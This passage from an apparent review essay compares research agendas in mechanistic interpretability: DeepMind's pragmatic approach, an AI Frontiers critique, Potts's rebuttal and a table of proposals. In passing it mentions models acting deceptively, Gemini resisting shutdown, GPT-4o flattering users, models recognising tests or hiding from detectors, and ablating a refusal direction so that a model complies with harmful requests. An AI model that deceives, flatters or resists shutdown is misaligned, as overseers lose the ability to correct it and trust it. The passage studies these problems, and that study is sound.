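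Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind had anticipated the general worry, and on their account much of the trap is avoidable. They say that a proxy task can itself test understanding, and they give the hidden-objective audit as an example. Another example is finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. A claim about mechanisms can also provide a test. If refusal depends on a single direction, then removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. They also say that a project contributing a new method has to beat simpler methods, while one contributing an insight mainly has to yield correct predictions that are not obvious.

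Whether success on a proxy task shows understanding depends on the task. DeepMind's team points out that in the hidden-objective audit, researchers could succeed by searching the training data instead of understanding the model. A wrong explanation can also produce correct predictions. Someone who wrongly believed that the toy model's replies depended on truth would still correctly predict the effect of adding the "truth vector". A proxy task tests an explanation only if rival explanations predict different results. DeepMind's list of what makes a good proxy omits this requirement, and adding it would answer much of Yogesh's complaint.

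### The case for scaling back

Some critics would move effort out of mechanistic work altogether. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares AI models to the weather and to living things. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte. The commentary argues that if such a short summary could capture the model's behaviour, the model would not have needed to be so large. It adds that the summary will leave out the rare cases that pose much of the danger.

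The commentary supports this with examples of past disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. A neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and its explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

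The argument from size is a good objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, but a weak one to explaining a single behaviour. For example, one sentence is enough to say that conflicting instructions accounted for most of Gemini's resistance to shutdown. The commentary itself favours representation engineering, which also involves looking inside models, since it reads and changes patterns spread over many neurons without tracing circuits. Probes and steering vectors work in much the same way, so the commentary's preferred methods are closer to those of DeepMind's team than its title suggests.

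Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to such doubts. He argues that networks are not too complex to explain, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and he points out that biologists face a harder task without giving up. He also gives examples of interpretability leading to improvements. In 2013 a method for visualising what an image classifier responds to led to a better classifier, and the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. He admits that some of his other examples, such as better ways of representing word positions in a model, count as interpretability only in a broad sense. Those examples show the value of studying networks carefully more than the value of mapping circuits.

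Potts concedes most of the sceptics' argument about safety. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing its training and instructions, without using circuit analysis. Ho uses the same episode to argue for better tools. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, and a good debugger might have turned that feeling into a specific finding. Ho's argument is compatible with Potts's account of what happened, but it concerns what might have happened.

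Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend money in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. For the long term he would invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Newer models tend to recognise tests, which suggests that this has begun sooner than a long-term plan would assume. He advises the field to do deeper theory, study phenomena that people care about, produce more concrete improvements and depend less on AI safety for its justification.

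Few of these proposals state what would count against them, so most of the last column below follows from their reasoning.

| Proposal | Fund first | Success | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic work (DeepMind) | Safety problems, with simple methods | Progress on a proxy task | Gains that disappear in newer models |
| Anthropic's new priorities | Monitoring unspoken misalignment; finding root causes | Effects on safety work within 6 to 18 months | Investigations that go just as well without activations |
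| Full understanding (Gao) | A fully interpretable GPT-1 | Simple circuits that pass stricter tests | Methods that never get past small models |
| Listing active features (Heimersheim) | Finding features without labels | A trustworthy, complete list | Methods that break between generations |
| General tools (Goodfire) | Scalable methods, run by agents | Faults traced and repaired in frontier models | More computing power without better explanations |
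| Trained assistants | Training on tasks that require understanding | Answers that people can check | Good predictions from concepts that nobody can interpret |
| Top-down methods (AI Frontiers) | Representation engineering | Models that meet safety objectives | Failures that only circuit-level work explains |

### What the disagreement turns on

Timelines are the most visible difference. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind want their work to be useful within about ten years and give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. A researcher who expects AGI to take decades can be more patient, although the team thinks short feedback loops would help even then.

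A project's chance of success probably matters more than when AGI arrives. Suppose a short project has a 50% chance of producing one unit of benefit. A ten-year project has a 10% chance of success and is useful only if AGI is at least ten years away, which has a 50% chance. The long project then has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 probability of being useful, so its benefit must be ten times as large for the two projects to have the same expected benefit. If AGI were certain to be at least ten years away, the benefit would need to be only five times as large. But if the long project's chance of success were 1%, the benefit would need to be fifty times as large even with that certainty. The example favours the long project, since a team could finish several short ones in the same period.

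Opinions about feasibility differ at least that much. Nanda said in an interview with Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The commenter who worried about models hiding from detectors would call an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort with plenty of AI labour. Agents now do a growing share of research, so that work could take less than ten years, which improves the odds that long projects succeed.

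Researchers also disagree about what will carry over to later models. A trained SAE, transcoder or verbaliser usually has to be retrained for each new model, so only the training method carries over. Gao hopes to learn general principles from small networks, and Heimersheim looks for mathematical regularities. DeepMind's team thinks that studying current frontier models is the more robust choice, and that knowledge of which methods work is what usually transfers.

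Simple methods can also fail to transfer. Prompt edits, for example, may not work on models that recognise replays. Strict method minimalism would delay building new tools until the simple ones have failed. That is sensible for a single project but risky for the whole field, because a good tool takes years to build and investigators would need it as soon as the simple ones failed. It seems wiser to set aside some funding now for tools that do not yet beat prompting, on condition that their developers test them on causal questions and not only on reconstruction.

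How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on their purpose. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which drives most of what they do, and a long tail of messy heuristics that researchers may never understand. They are content to work with the legible part. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, the danger lies in the tail. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular server can often explain it from the main factors, because the behaviour has already happened and gives them something definite to test. The tail matters more to a developer who wants assurance that a model will never do such a thing, and none of the proposals can provide that assurance yet.
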